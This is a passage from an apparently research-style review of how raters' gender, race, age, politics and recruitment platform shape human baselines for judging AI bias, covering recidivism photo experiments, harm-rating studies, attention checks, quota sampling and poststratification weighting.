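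A more promising explanation is that raters who fear being prejudiced against a Black defendant correct for it by choosing a more lenient answer than they otherwise would. *Adult's veracity judgments of Black and White children's statements* (Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy, 2023) found evidence of this in another task. In the study, 593 Black and white adults recruited on Prolific read about children who denied cheating on a test or damaging a laptop. A photograph and a name signalled each child's race. Participants tended to believe the Black children but showed no such tendency with the white children, and the size of this effect depended on how much they wanted to avoid prejudice and their reasons for wanting to.

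Zanette and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with adult speakers. White participants looked at the "lie" option sooner when the speaker was Black, but still judged Black speakers more honest than white ones. This suggests that the participants overrode their first reaction.

Correction would explain why women's predictions fell most for Black defendants in the first recidivism experiment. The published error rates imply that men's predictions for Black defendants also fell, by about one point. But a label alone had almost no effect, though it should have given a worried rater the same reason to be lenient. Raters may have overlooked one word in a paragraph. Correction also only partly explains the second experiment, because women predicted more reoffending for the Black version of a profile than for the version without race.

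The women may also have differed from the men in other ways. In *A video intervention reduces racial bias in a representative sample*, a study of US adults, men scored 25.8 percent higher than women on a measure of bias against African Americans, and Republicans scored 14.0 percent higher than everyone else. If the women on Mechanical Turk were more likely than the men to be Democrats, politics could explain part of an apparent gender effect. The researchers assigned the race cues at random, but they could not do the same with raters' gender. A regression could include interactions between the cues and politics, age or education, but only if the researchers had collected that information.

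The photographs themselves could matter too. In *The Judgment Bias Task*, Axt, Nguyen and Nosek had students choose applicants for an honor society using grades, recommendation letters and interview scores. Each application also had a photograph, which should have been irrelevant. Across a series of studies, people favoured more attractive applicants, sometimes without intending to. If the Black volunteers in the face database looked friendlier or more attractive than the white ones, raters could have responded to that rather than to race.

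This could explain the gender difference only if women and men saw the same photographs differently. *Race and Gender-Based Perceptions of Older Septuagenarian Adults* reports such a difference, using a proper interaction test. Women and men each rated photographs of their own gender as more attractive. That would predict the wrong result here, because 803 of the 1,000 defendants were men and it was the female raters who became more lenient. The comparison is loose, since the people in those photographs were in their seventies.

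The repeated pattern of significant results for women but not for men could still be due to chance. Suppose a cue has the same effect on both genders, and each group has a 50 percent chance of producing a significant result. Exactly one group will then reach significance half the time. If that group is women in one experiment, there is a 25 percent chance that a second experiment will also give a significant result for women and not for men. The repeated pattern is therefore weaker evidence of a gender difference than it first appears. Chance is a weaker explanation for the difference between the white version and the version without race, where the estimated interaction is larger than its margin of error.

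Of these explanations, correction best fits the results for Black and white profiles. Women's apparently greater response could come from their politics or their gender. None of the explanations accounts for why the effect of adding cues reversed.

### Replications and related studies

No published study appears to have repeated the photograph experiments with new raters. The closest follow-up, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024), used the same pairs of defendants and photographs to test language models. The apparent humanizing effect of photographs did not carry over to all the models. Adding an image changed the models' predictions whatever the image showed, so a photograph condition needs a good control. This comparison was imperfect because the researchers also told the models to act as a judge whenever they supplied an image.

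The data from Dressel and Farid's experiment include the raters' demographics, so researchers could already use them to test whether a race label affects female and male raters differently, but not whether a photograph does.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Mallari and colleagues cite two studies, one on hiring and one on social rating systems, in which female and male Mechanical Turk workers reacted differently to race or gender. They also cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which raters using a risk assessment tool predicted higher risk for Black defendants, the opposite of the leniency that Mallari and colleagues found in their second experiment. Zanette and colleagues did find leniency towards Black people, but among both Black and white adults, so it may not be limited to one group of raters.

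### Labels, names and photographs

A label is the most precise race cue because it conveys little besides race. But it's easy to miss in a long description, and a rater who notices it may guess that the study is about race. Photographs are harder to ignore, but they also show age, expression and attractiveness. They don't always have a larger effect than labels, either. White American voters have penalized Latino candidates more when a written label gave the candidates' ethnicity than when a photograph and a name conveyed it.

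Names are common in hiring studies because real applications include them. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems treat people differently according to their names, asked ten volunteers what they inferred from 30 names alone. Some of the names, such as Emily Walsh and Jamal Washington, came from a well-known hiring experiment. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97.3 percent of ratings.

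But the names also signalled other things. The volunteers rated Black-coded names as lower in social class in 56 percent of ratings, and white-coded names in none. They found Black-coded names less familiar, with an average of 3.01 on a five-point scale compared with 3.95 for white-coded names. They read Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the volunteers found the Black-coded names easiest to pronounce and the white-coded names hardest.

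A rater who prefers Emily Walsh to an equally qualified Lakisha Washington may be reacting to race, presumed social class or an unfamiliar name. The experiment would show that the name disadvantaged the applicant, which matters in itself, but not how much of the disadvantage came from race alone. Separating race from class would require Black- and white-coded names that people associate with the same social class.

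The 56 percent is a rough figure because it comes from a convenience sample of ten volunteers recruited by the researchers. The perfect score for race is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the volunteers were asked about race directly. A rater reading 50 résumés may never think about the applicant's race, and would then be like the raters who overlooked the label.

These differences make it risky to compare a crowd that saw one kind of cue with an AI system that received another. If the system was given names and the crowd saw photographs, a gap in their apparent racial bias may come from the cues.

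### When the gender mix is unreported

An unreported gender mix among raters probably matters little for accuracy in the recidivism task. Average accuracy stayed between 61.9 and 62.6 percent in all four conditions of the first photograph experiment, because conditions with fewer false alarms also had more missed reoffenders.

The crowd's gender mix matters more when researchers compare how often a crowd and an AI system predict reoffending. With no information about race, women predicted reoffending in 56.6 percent of cases and men in 52.4 percent. A system with a rate of 54.5 percent would look harsher than a crowd of men and more lenient than a crowd of women. The 4.2-point gap between women and men is larger than the effect of any race cue in either experiment.

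A crowd's gender mix can also change its apparent sensitivity to race cues. Suppose that adding a label and photograph lowers an AI system's predictions by 1.5 points. Based on the estimates from the first experiment, the same cues would lower a crowd's predictions by 0.9 points if it were 30 percent women and by 1.9 points if it were 70 percent women. The same system would therefore look more sensitive than the first crowd and less sensitive than the second.

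Because the gender difference is uncertain, a researcher can't correct an old baseline by guessing its raters' gender mix and applying these estimates. If the mix is unknown, a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that a system is more or less biased than "people", though a gap of ten points would be hard to explain by the gender mix. If researchers publish each rater's gender with the answers, others can test the interaction and reweight the results for a different population.

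## How far other rater characteristics change judgements

Raters' race, age, politics, education and experience of discrimination can also affect a crowd's answers. Most of the reported average differences are small, and some are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for each person having given many answers. Even a small difference can shift a crowd's average, though it barely helps predict one rater's answer.

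### Judgements of fairness and harm

In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner, Ash and colleagues studied fairness in content moderation. They recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk and 500 on Prolific, and showed each of them 20 pairs of comments that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Raters decided whether it would be unfair to delete only one comment in a pair or whether different treatment could be justified. The researchers chose pairs that had divided earlier raters.

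One regression included gender, race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, so the estimate for each trait holds the others constant. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Raters aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger raters of accepting different treatment. (The paper's text reverses this direction, but its table is clear.) Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats. Compared with raters who had a bachelor's degree, those with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds, and those who had not finished high school had 0.56 times. If 40 percent of each comparison group accepted different treatment, these ratios would correspond to 36 percent of older raters, 35 percent of independents, 34 percent of raters with only a high school education and 27 percent of those who had not finished high school.

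Gender made no difference (odds ratio 1.01). The differences between white and non-white raters, between LGBTQ+ and other raters, and between Republicans and Democrats were not significant either. The regression the researchers describe treats every answer as independent, so the p-values for the other traits are probably too low. The analysis of the photograph experiments seems to have made the same assumption.

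The raters also guessed how the average American would answer, and the age difference reversed. The odds of expecting the average American to accept different treatment were 1.27 times as high for older raters as for younger ones. So whether older raters look stricter or more lenient than younger ones depends on which question a researcher uses for the baseline.

In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 Prolific participants image search results that earlier researchers had identified as biased. Participants rated the harm on a seven-point scale. The table gives the percentage who called the results somewhat, very or totally harmful. "Yes" means the participant belonged to a group that the team classed as marginalized.

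| Search results | Gender: yes / no | Sexual orientation: yes / no | Race: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors or doctors, all men | 69.1 / 45.2 | 67.1 / 56.5 | 54.9 / 61.6 |
| Couples or weddings, all heterosexual | 41.6 / 23.5 | 47.2 / 27.7 | 27.6 / 35.2 |
| Babies or CEOs, all white | 74.5 / 56.0 | 75.9 / 61.6 | 62.9 / 66.2 |

The gaps for gender and sexual orientation are large, and they remained when the researchers controlled for participants' other two identities, experience of discrimination, friends and family in marginalized groups, awareness of social bias, media exposure and familiarity with algorithms. Participants of marginalized genders still had about 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a higher harm rating, and those of marginalized sexual orientations had 1.25 to 1.84 times the odds. The regressions did not include age, education or politics, which could explain part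 of both differences.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants from marginalized races gave significantly lower harm ratings for the couples and weddings, and their ratings did not differ significantly in the other two cases. For the white babies and CEOs, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.16, which rules out a racial difference as large as the one for gender. The analysis held experience of discrimination constant, which could hide a racial difference if discrimination is what makes people notice bias. But the raw percentages also run in the opposite direction from the prediction.

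Participants who reported more everyday discrimination had about 1.3 to 1.5 times the odds of giving a higher harm rating in all three cases. Their experiences may have made them more alert to harm, or people who readily see unfairness may both report more discrimination and give higher ratings. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Recent studies of AI-generated images also report group differences. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), harm ratings differed significantly between ethnic groups and weakly between age groups, after controls for raters' other traits and the topic of the image. The differences were smaller when raters estimated how harmful other people would find an image. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher harm ratings than men. The difference between non-white and white raters was weak (correlation τ = 0.074), but it barely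 changed when the researchers removed 200 images that depicted race or nationality, so it did not come only from how people reacted to images of their own group.

### Judgements of faces

In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues, 2023), 98 Prolific raters each used a slider to estimate the income of the people in 14 portraits. They also rated traits such as warmth, competence and social status. The researchers recruited 14 raters from each of seven ethnic groups, half of them women, and balanced the portraits in the same way. All the portraits showed people with neutral expressions who looked between 27 and 40.

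Effect sizes here are partial eta squared, the share of variance an effect accounts for after variance due to the other effects is removed. The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had a large effect on income estimates (0.35), while the rater's ethnicity had no significant effect (0.06, p = 0.49). However, the rater's ethnicity interacted with that of the person in the portrait (0.14, p < 0.001), so raters from different groups gave similar estimates on average but differed in which faces they thought belonged to richer people. With this many groups, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.06 for both the rater's ethnicity and the interaction, so the 0.14 overstates the interaction.

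The rater's sex had no significant effect on any of the ratings. The raters lived in 21 countries, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may come from nationality. Haliburton and colleagues chose not to test which groups favoured which, so their study shows that rater ethnicity affects ratings in this task, but not in what direction.

Small samples can also make a difference look more definite than it is. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers in the United States and India for ten words or short phrases describing each of 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which Mallari and colleagues also used. Among US workers, white men used at least one abstract word, such as "beautiful" or "stubborn", in 82 percent of their descriptions of white women, while white women did so in 61 percent. The researchers marked only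 this one of eight such comparisons as significant, and its two-sided p-value is about 0.05. One such result in eight tests is not surprising even if male and female workers describe people in the same way.

### A racial difference reanalyzed

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, reported that Black raters found the same comments more offensive than other raters did. They recruited 1,484 people on Prolific for four language tasks, using samples that matched the US population in sex, age and race. For the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

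The regression controlled for the comment and the rater's gender, race, age and education. Compared with Asian raters' scores, Black raters' scores were 0.18 points higher and white raters' were 0.10 points lower. Raters aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Women's and men's scores differed by only 0.02 points, and education had no significant effect.

The model had no term for the rater, so it also treated each person's 50 answers as independent. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the analysis with a random intercept for each rater, which allows for some people being more severe overall than others. The table shows some of the estimated differences, in points, with standard errors in brackets.

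| Comparison | Without a term for the rater | With a term for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | +0.18 (0.04), p < 0.001 | +0.19 (0.16), p = 0.24 |
| White and Asian raters | −0.11 (0.04), p = 0.005 | −0.10 (0.13), p = 0.46 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 (0.08), p < 0.001 | −0.40 (0.28), p = 0.16 |
| Women and men | −0.02 (0.02), p = 0.30 | −0.01 (0.07), p = 0.84 |

The estimates barely changed, but the standard errors grew to about 3.6 times their original size, and no demographic trait still had a significant effect. For comparing groups, each person's 50 answers gave about as much information as four independent ones (50 / 3.6²).

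This does not show that the groups agree, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to +0.50. The true difference could be zero or more than twice the original estimate. Comparisons with Asian raters are imprecise because a sample that mirrors the US population contains few of them. The estimated difference between Black and white raters is larger, at 0.29 points, and involves bigger groups, so it might have stayed significant, but the published table does not test it.

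Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with the dataset's original scores. White raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the originals, and Black and Asian raters' had correlations of about 0.4. The researchers inferred that white people had probably supplied most of the original ratings. The number of raters could explain the same pattern. Each comment had about nine raters, of whom perhaps six were white and one was Black. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.29, the agreement coefficient in this study, the average of six people's ratings has a reliability of

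(6 × 0.29) / (1 + 5 × 0.29) = 0.71

By the attenuation formula, a single rater's scores from the same population would then correlate with the original scores at about 0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71), or 0.42. The correlation for Black raters' scores was close to this, so the correlations are little evidence about who made the original ratings.

Maurer and colleagues then analyzed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments. In two of them, including Pei and Jurgens's, no rater trait had a clear effect on its own. Some traits affected ratings in combination with other traits or for certain comments. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In a dataset of hate speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it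 could easily have missed modest differences.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analyzes harm ratings from 1,416 people and includes a term for each rater from the start. Women's ratings were 0.08 points higher than men's, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.23, which rules out a large difference. The intervals for most age and ethnic groups also included zero, but the one for Black raters, from −1.1 to 4.9, is too wide to support a conclusion. People aged 18 to 24 gave ratings 0.30 points lower than those aged 25 to 34.

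### Group averages and individual answers

Even a well-established difference between groups may reveal very little about one person. Suppose two groups of 400 people rate how harmful a comment is. Ratings in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages differ by 0.2. The standard error of that difference is √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.07. The gap is almost three standard errors from zero (p = 0.005), so a researcher would be confident that it exists.

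Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so group membership contributes a variance of 0.1², or 0.01. The variance within the groups is 1. The share of all variance that membership explains is therefore

0.01 / (1 + 0.01) = 1 percent

The distributions of the two groups' ratings overlap by 92 percent. A randomly chosen person from the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than one from the lower-rating group 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Knowing someone's group reduces the typical error in predicting their rating by only half a percent.

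The gap is even harder to see in agreement between pairs of raters. If everyone answers "harmful" when their rating is above the overall average, 54 percent of the higher group and 46 percent of the lower group will give that answer. Two people from the same group will agree 50.3 percent of the time, and two people from different groups 49.7 percent. An eight-point gap between the groups therefore produces a difference in agreement of less than one point.

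*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three datasets in which many people judged the same texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in answers to the same text, and in two of the datasets none explained more than 2.6 percent. Pairs of raters agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time overall, and sharing a demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

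A low share of variance does not always mean a small gap between groups, because the share also depends on the groups' sizes. If 5 percent of raters belong to a minority whose average rating is one standard deviation higher than everyone else's, membership explains only 4.5 percent of the variance, even though the minority views the comment very differently.

Averaging people's answers makes group differences easier to see because individual quirks cancel out. If those quirks have variance σ², they add only σ²/*n* to the variance of an average of *n* people's answers, while a difference between groups does not shrink as *n* grows. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they gave language models the demographic profile of each rater whose answer the models had to predict. The profiles barely improved predictions for individuals, raising accuracy from 58.7 to at most 58.9 percent on a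 measure where guessing gives 50. But in the best version, they reduced the squared error between the average prediction for each text and the crowd's average by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

Some of that improvement probably has little to do with knowing how groups differ. Without profiles, the models overestimated how much people would agree. For 37 percent of the texts, they predicted that fewer than 10 percent of people would be offended, when this was true of only 17 percent of the texts. With profiles, they made that prediction for about 26 percent. Simply telling the models that raters vary might have achieved part of this reduction.

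### When a difference is an error

If a task has a recorded outcome, differences between groups of raters can be differences in accuracy. Pei and Jurgens included such a task, in which 459 people each read ten short passages and highlighted the answers to questions. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the highlighted text matched an answer key. With the question and the other traits held constant, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education. Women scored 0.03 lower than men, and Black and Hispanic raters scored 0.09 and 0.15 lower than Asian raters. The researchers suggest that unequal access to education is a likely reason for such gaps. This regression also lacked a term for the rater, so the differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

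A lower score here usually means a worse answer, not a different point of view, but answer keys also contain mistakes. When Pei and Jurgens examined 50 imperfect answers by hand, they found eight cases in which the crowd was right and the key was wrong. If one group spots such mistakes more often, it will lose points for correct answers.

Ratings of how offensive a comment is cannot be checked against an outcome. If older people object to a joke that younger people find harmless, neither group has a fact wrong, and averaging their answers does not bring the result closer to a correct answer. Raters can also differ through carelessness or misunderstanding, so not every answer is a considered view.

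The income estimates in the portrait study fall between these cases. The people in the photographs had real incomes, so when two groups of raters gave different estimates for the same face, at least one group was wrong. Nobody had recorded the incomes, though, so the study can't show which.

Predictions of reoffending can be checked against records of new arrests. If two groups of raters give different average probabilities for the same defendants, at most one average can match the share who are arrested again, so at least one group is wrong about the overall risk. Yes-or-no answers can depend more on raters' values, because raters who see the same risk may still disagree about whether it is worse to wrongly predict reoffending or to fail to predict it.

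In other tasks, a single rating mixes errors and values. Kingsley and colleagues read the explanations of 108 participants who had said biased search results were not harmful. Forty-seven judged the results on technical grounds, such as whether they matched the search term. Ten thought the results just reflected society. These people could know what the images showed and still disagree with others about harm. Another 31 thought the results were diverse enough, often because they had looked for different races and paid less attention to gender or sexual orientation. Some of them may have missed something that would have changed their rating. A researcher could check by pointing out what they had missed and asking again. Those who changed their answer had probably overlooked something, while those who kept it would be expressing a view about harm.

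### Whether a baseline should keep group differences

Pei and Jurgens argue that on subjective tasks, differences between groups are "valid differences in views" and that datasets should preserve them, but a majority vote removes them. Suppose 80 of 100 raters find a comment harmless, and most of the 20 who object belong to the group it insults. An AI system that calls the comment harmless would agree with the majority, and the baseline would not show that the people most affected disagreed.

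Group differences can also be concentrated in a few cases, so that an average over the whole dataset hides them. Maurer and colleagues found evidence that women rate comments containing slurs related to prostitution as more toxic than men do. They recommend having many women from different backgrounds rate comments with slurs aimed at women. A trait that explains 1 percent of the variation in ratings across thousands of comments may explain far more of the variation in the few dozen comments about people with that trait.

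Other researchers object that demographic categories are a poor substitute for individual views. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from their group's average. It also notes that raters' traits often don't explain disagreement on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

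Lerner and colleagues trained models on the answers of separate groups of raters. A model trained on non-white raters' answers predicted other answers from non-white raters with 55.6 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. A model trained on white raters' answers predicted non-white raters' answers with 58.4 percent accuracy, so matching the raters' race did not improve the predictions. However, the groups' training sets may have differed in size and consistency, and the answers were guesses about the average American.

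Specific questions about attitudes seem to predict judgements better than demographic categories do. In one dataset that Maurer and colleagues analyzed, the only rater characteristics with a consistent effect of their own were whether the person was comfortable seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. This result is of limited use because wanting a comment removed is almost the same judgement as finding it toxic. A more useful result is that, in another dataset, people who placed more importance on protecting others from harm judged comments differently. When the researchers split the raters at random, this effect appeared in both halves, as did only about half of all the effects they found.

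These two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the first is mainly about averages and the second is about individuals. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system's harm ratings match those of older people needs older raters, even though age is a poor predictor of any one person's rating. But they would be wrong to fill in a missing 70-year-old's answer from the average for that age group, or to treat the only Black rater of a comment as a measure of what Black people think. Keeping each person's individual answers alongside their traits lets researchers study group averages without making either mistake.

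## Who is recruited and how their answers are weighted

When groups of raters answer differently, a crowd's average depends on how many people from each group it contains. Suppose that adding a photograph to a vignette lowers predicted reoffending by 8 percentage points among women and by 1 point among men. (These invented effects are much larger than those in the photograph experiments.) If *w* is the share of women in the crowd, the average drop is

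8 × *w* + 1 × (1 − *w*)

The drop is 3.8 points if the crowd is 40 percent women, 4.6 points at 51 percent and 5.2 points at 60 percent.

The share of women in the final data depends on who joins the platform, whom the researchers allow to take part, who accepts the task and who passes the checks.

### From the platform to the final data

Platforms attract different people. In 2024, Kay gave the same questionnaire to US samples from three platforms (*Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, 2025). Women made up 22.5 percent of 400 people on Mechanical Turk and 19 percent of another 600 there who had long records and high approval rates. They made up 55 percent of 100 people on Prolific and 53 percent of 100 on Connect, which CloudResearch runs. With the invented effects above, the drop would be 2.3 points in the 19 percent sample and about 4.9 points in the Prolific sample.

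These figures can't fill gaps in older studies, because a platform's membership changes. The published averages from the first photograph experiment imply that roughly half of its Mechanical Turk raters were women. Prolific's membership changed within weeks after a TikTok video in July 2021 recommended the site as a way to earn money. Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* reports that about 30,000 people signed up, most of them women in their twenties. Researchers who had set no limits on who could take part found their samples full of young women. Prolific gave researchers credit for its fees on studies in which fewer than a quarter of participants were men.

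Researchers then set eligibility rules, often a country of residence and a minimum approval rate for past work. People can get around the residence rule. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker IDs, and quotes a researcher who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English. Approval rates are also less reliable than they seem, as the example of Kay's experienced workers below shows.

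Some eligible people never see the task, and others turn it down. A low fee or a dull description can put off people with better-paid options. The task's title, such as "Predicting Crime" in the 2018 experiment, also affects who accepts. Researchers rarely learn anything about those who declined, so selection at this step is the hardest to correct for.

Finally, attention checks may remove more people from one group than another. Suppose 500 women and 500 men finish a task, and 10 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men fail a check. The remaining crowd of 450 women and 350 men is 56 percent women, and the hypothetical drop grows from 4.5 to 4.9 points.

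A few attention checks seem to do more good than harm. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a study of 13,053 people, found that two attention checks near the start improved answer quality without making the samples less representative.

### Careless answers

Kay measured carelessness with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read both should agree with one and disagree with the other, so their answers should be negatively correlated. On Prolific and Connect, the answers to most pairs were. On Mechanical Turk, the answers to over 96 percent of the pairs were positively correlated, which can happen when many people give the same answer to everything. Neither removing people who failed common attention checks nor recruiting only experienced workers with approval rates above 95 percent solved the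 problem.

Between 43 and 48 percent of people in the two Mechanical Turk samples tended to answer contradictory statements in the same direction, compared with 1 percent on Connect and none on Prolific. Someone who agrees with everything may also have clicked a gender at random, so even the figure of 19 percent women is doubtful.

Careless raters can affect the result as much as the gender mix does. A rater who doesn't look at the cases won't react to a photograph. If 20 percent of the raters in a crowd that is 51 percent women don't look, the average drop shrinks from 4.6 to 3.7 points, which is slightly smaller than the drop in an attentive crowd that is 40 percent women.

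Mechanical Turk has closed, but data quality still varies among the remaining platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Panels that recruit and manage their own members gave better data than marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. These panels also cost less per usable answer, despite higher prices. Prolific runs such a panel and paid for the study, which is a reason for caution, although Kay also got better results from Prolific than from Mechanical Turk.

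Prolific reports that applicants go through more than 50 identity and behaviour checks and that 55 percent pass (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*). This screening probably improves the answers, but it also limits the pool to people who were willing and able to get through the checks.

### Quotas and representative samples

A researcher can try to control the makeup of a crowd before collecting any answers. In quota sampling, the researcher recruits people until the sample has a set number of each type, such as men and women or different age groups. The Government Analysis Function's *Quota sampling guidance* (2018) classes this as non-probability sampling, because nobody knows how likely each member of the population was to be selected.

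The organizer of a probability panel draws people from a list that covers the population, such as a list of home addresses, and invites them to join. Raynes and Marlar (2026), of the polling company Gallup, note that such panels cost more per survey but tend to provide better data than samples of volunteers. People can still refuse the invitation, so a probability panel reduces self-selection but does not remove it.

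The "representative sample" that Prolific offers is a quota sample of its own members. The standard version matches the adult population of the United States or the United Kingdom on age, sex and ethnicity. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 subgroups. Each subgroup gets at least one place, and population shares determine how the rest are divided. With the minimum of 300 participants, a subgroup may include only one person.

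Places go mainly to whoever takes them first. If some are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age limits on them. Prolific says that most samples have an "accuracy" of 95 percent or higher, which is the share of demographic requirements that participants met. It does not measure how closely their answers match the public's. A sample with perfect accuracy could still contain too many graduates, because the quotas do not cover education.

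In the comparison of nine samples, those with demographic quotas were closer to the population in their attitudes as well as in the traits the quotas covered, but their respondents often gave less valid answers. According to a summary of *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, a likely reason is that about 70 percent of respondents in the two main quota samples used mobile phones, compared with under 10 percent in the others. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a crowd that is more representative of the public and one that reads more carefully. Careful reading may matter more for vignettes that give ten facts about a defendant.

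### Poststratification

Researchers can also correct a crowd's composition after collecting the answers. Poststratification divides raters into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the crowd

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this formula to people who label data for AI systems. The method then repeats the answers of underrepresented raters until the dataset has the right proportions, so a model trained on it learns from a more balanced group of raters.

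Take the crowd that was 40 percent women and a population that is 51 percent women. Each woman gets a weight of 0.51 / 0.40, or 1.275, and each man a weight of 0.49 / 0.60, or 0.817. The weighted drop is

0.40 × 1.275 × 8 + 0.60 × 0.817 × 1 = 4.6 points

which is the figure for a crowd with the right gender mix.

Large weights make the result less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few people. If answers vary by the same amount within every group, the effective number of raters is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is now each rater's weight. For the crowd with 40 percent women, this is 95 percent of the actual number. In a crowd with only 19 percent women, each woman would need a weight of 2.7, and 1,000 raters would give as much precision as about 600 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no raters in the crowd.

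### Why weighting can fail

The calculation assumes that women in the crowd react the same way as women in the population. Suppose the photograph lowers predictions by 10 points among women under 45 and by 2 points among older women. If three-quarters of the women in the crowd are under 45, their average drop is 8 points, as before. But if 45 percent of women in the population are under 45, the average drop for all women is 5.6 points. If the drop for men is still 1 point, the true drop for the population is 3.3 points.

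Weighting the crowd's answers by gender moved the estimate from 3.8 points to 4.6, further from the truth, because it gave more influence to an unrepresentative group of women.

Weighting by gender and age together would give the right answer here, but only because age is easy to ask about and the census records it. If women who join platforms differ from other women in how much they worry about appearing prejudiced, a researcher would need to measure that worry in the crowd and know how common it is in the population. Researchers rarely have both figures. Quotas also assume that people who join platforms resemble others of the same gender and age, so a "representative" crowd of women aged 45 to 54 can still differ from other women that age.

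The comparison of nine samples provides some direct evidence of this failure. It included a well-known experiment on whether people react differently to the words "welfare" and "poor". According to the summary, every sample showed the average effect, but only the more representative samples showed that it varied with party, race and age. Weighting recovered the average effect even on Mechanical Turk, but not the differences between groups. A gender difference in the effect of a photograph is also a difference between groups, so weighting an unrepresentative crowd is a poor way to estimate it. A second experiment, on how people choose between risky options, gave similar results in every sample and demographic group, so the choice of crowd hardly matters for effects like that.

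### Which population the claim is about

A researcher has to decide whom the crowd should represent before setting quotas or weights, and that depends on the claim. If the claim is that a tool is less swayed by photographs than the public, the crowd should represent all adults. For a comparison with jurors, it should represent the people who serve on juries, which excludes non-citizens in US courts. A claim about hiring calls for recruiters, because matching a crowd to the census would not make it judge résumés as recruiters do.

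A company might also say that its tool would seem fair to the people it judges. About 80 percent of the Broward County defendants were men. In an invented example, weighting a crowd to match them would give a photograph effect of 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the public. Neither figure is more correct, but anyone who reports either should name the population. Gender is also only a small part of how defendants differ from other people, and weighting can't make a crowd represent them if few of its members have ever been arrested.

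*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education. The sample is meant to cover a wide range of human ability while leaving out people without the schooling that many real tasks assume. Researchers would then report the percentage of this sample that an AI system outperforms.

The education rule makes the human baseline harder to outperform, especially in countries where many adults don't meet the rule. Suppose a system outperforms 50 percent of adults who meet it and 80 percent of those who don't. The system then outperforms 53 percent of all adults in a country where 10 percent don't meet the rule, and 65 percent in a country where half don't.

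The rule makes sense for measuring cognitive ability. For judgements of fairness, it would exclude people whose views count as much as anyone's. Lerner and colleagues found that raters who had not finished high school answered differently from graduates. The rule is also hard to apply on Prolific, where researchers cannot combine a representative sample with an education filter. They could ask about education during the study and drop participants who don't meet the rule, but the quotas would not ensure that the rest matched the educated population.

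Some studies recruit equal numbers from each group instead of matching the census, as Haliburton and colleagues did with seven ethnic groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and 60 percent of its members and 20 percent of everyone else find a comment harmful. The table shows what happens with 400 raters.

| | Matched to the census | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minority raters | 40 | 200 |
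| Margin of error for the minority | ±15 points | ±7 points |
| Share of the whole crowd who say "harmful" | 24% | 40% |

Equal groups are better for comparing the minority with everyone else, but the crowd's overall figure of 40 percent does not describe any real population. Weighting minority raters by 0.2 and the others by 1.8 brings it back to 24 percent. The weighted figure has a margin of error of about five points, compared with four for the census sample. A researcher who wants both the comparison and a population estimate can recruit equal groups and weight their answers afterwards, as long as the report clearly labels each figure.

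### Raters who use language models

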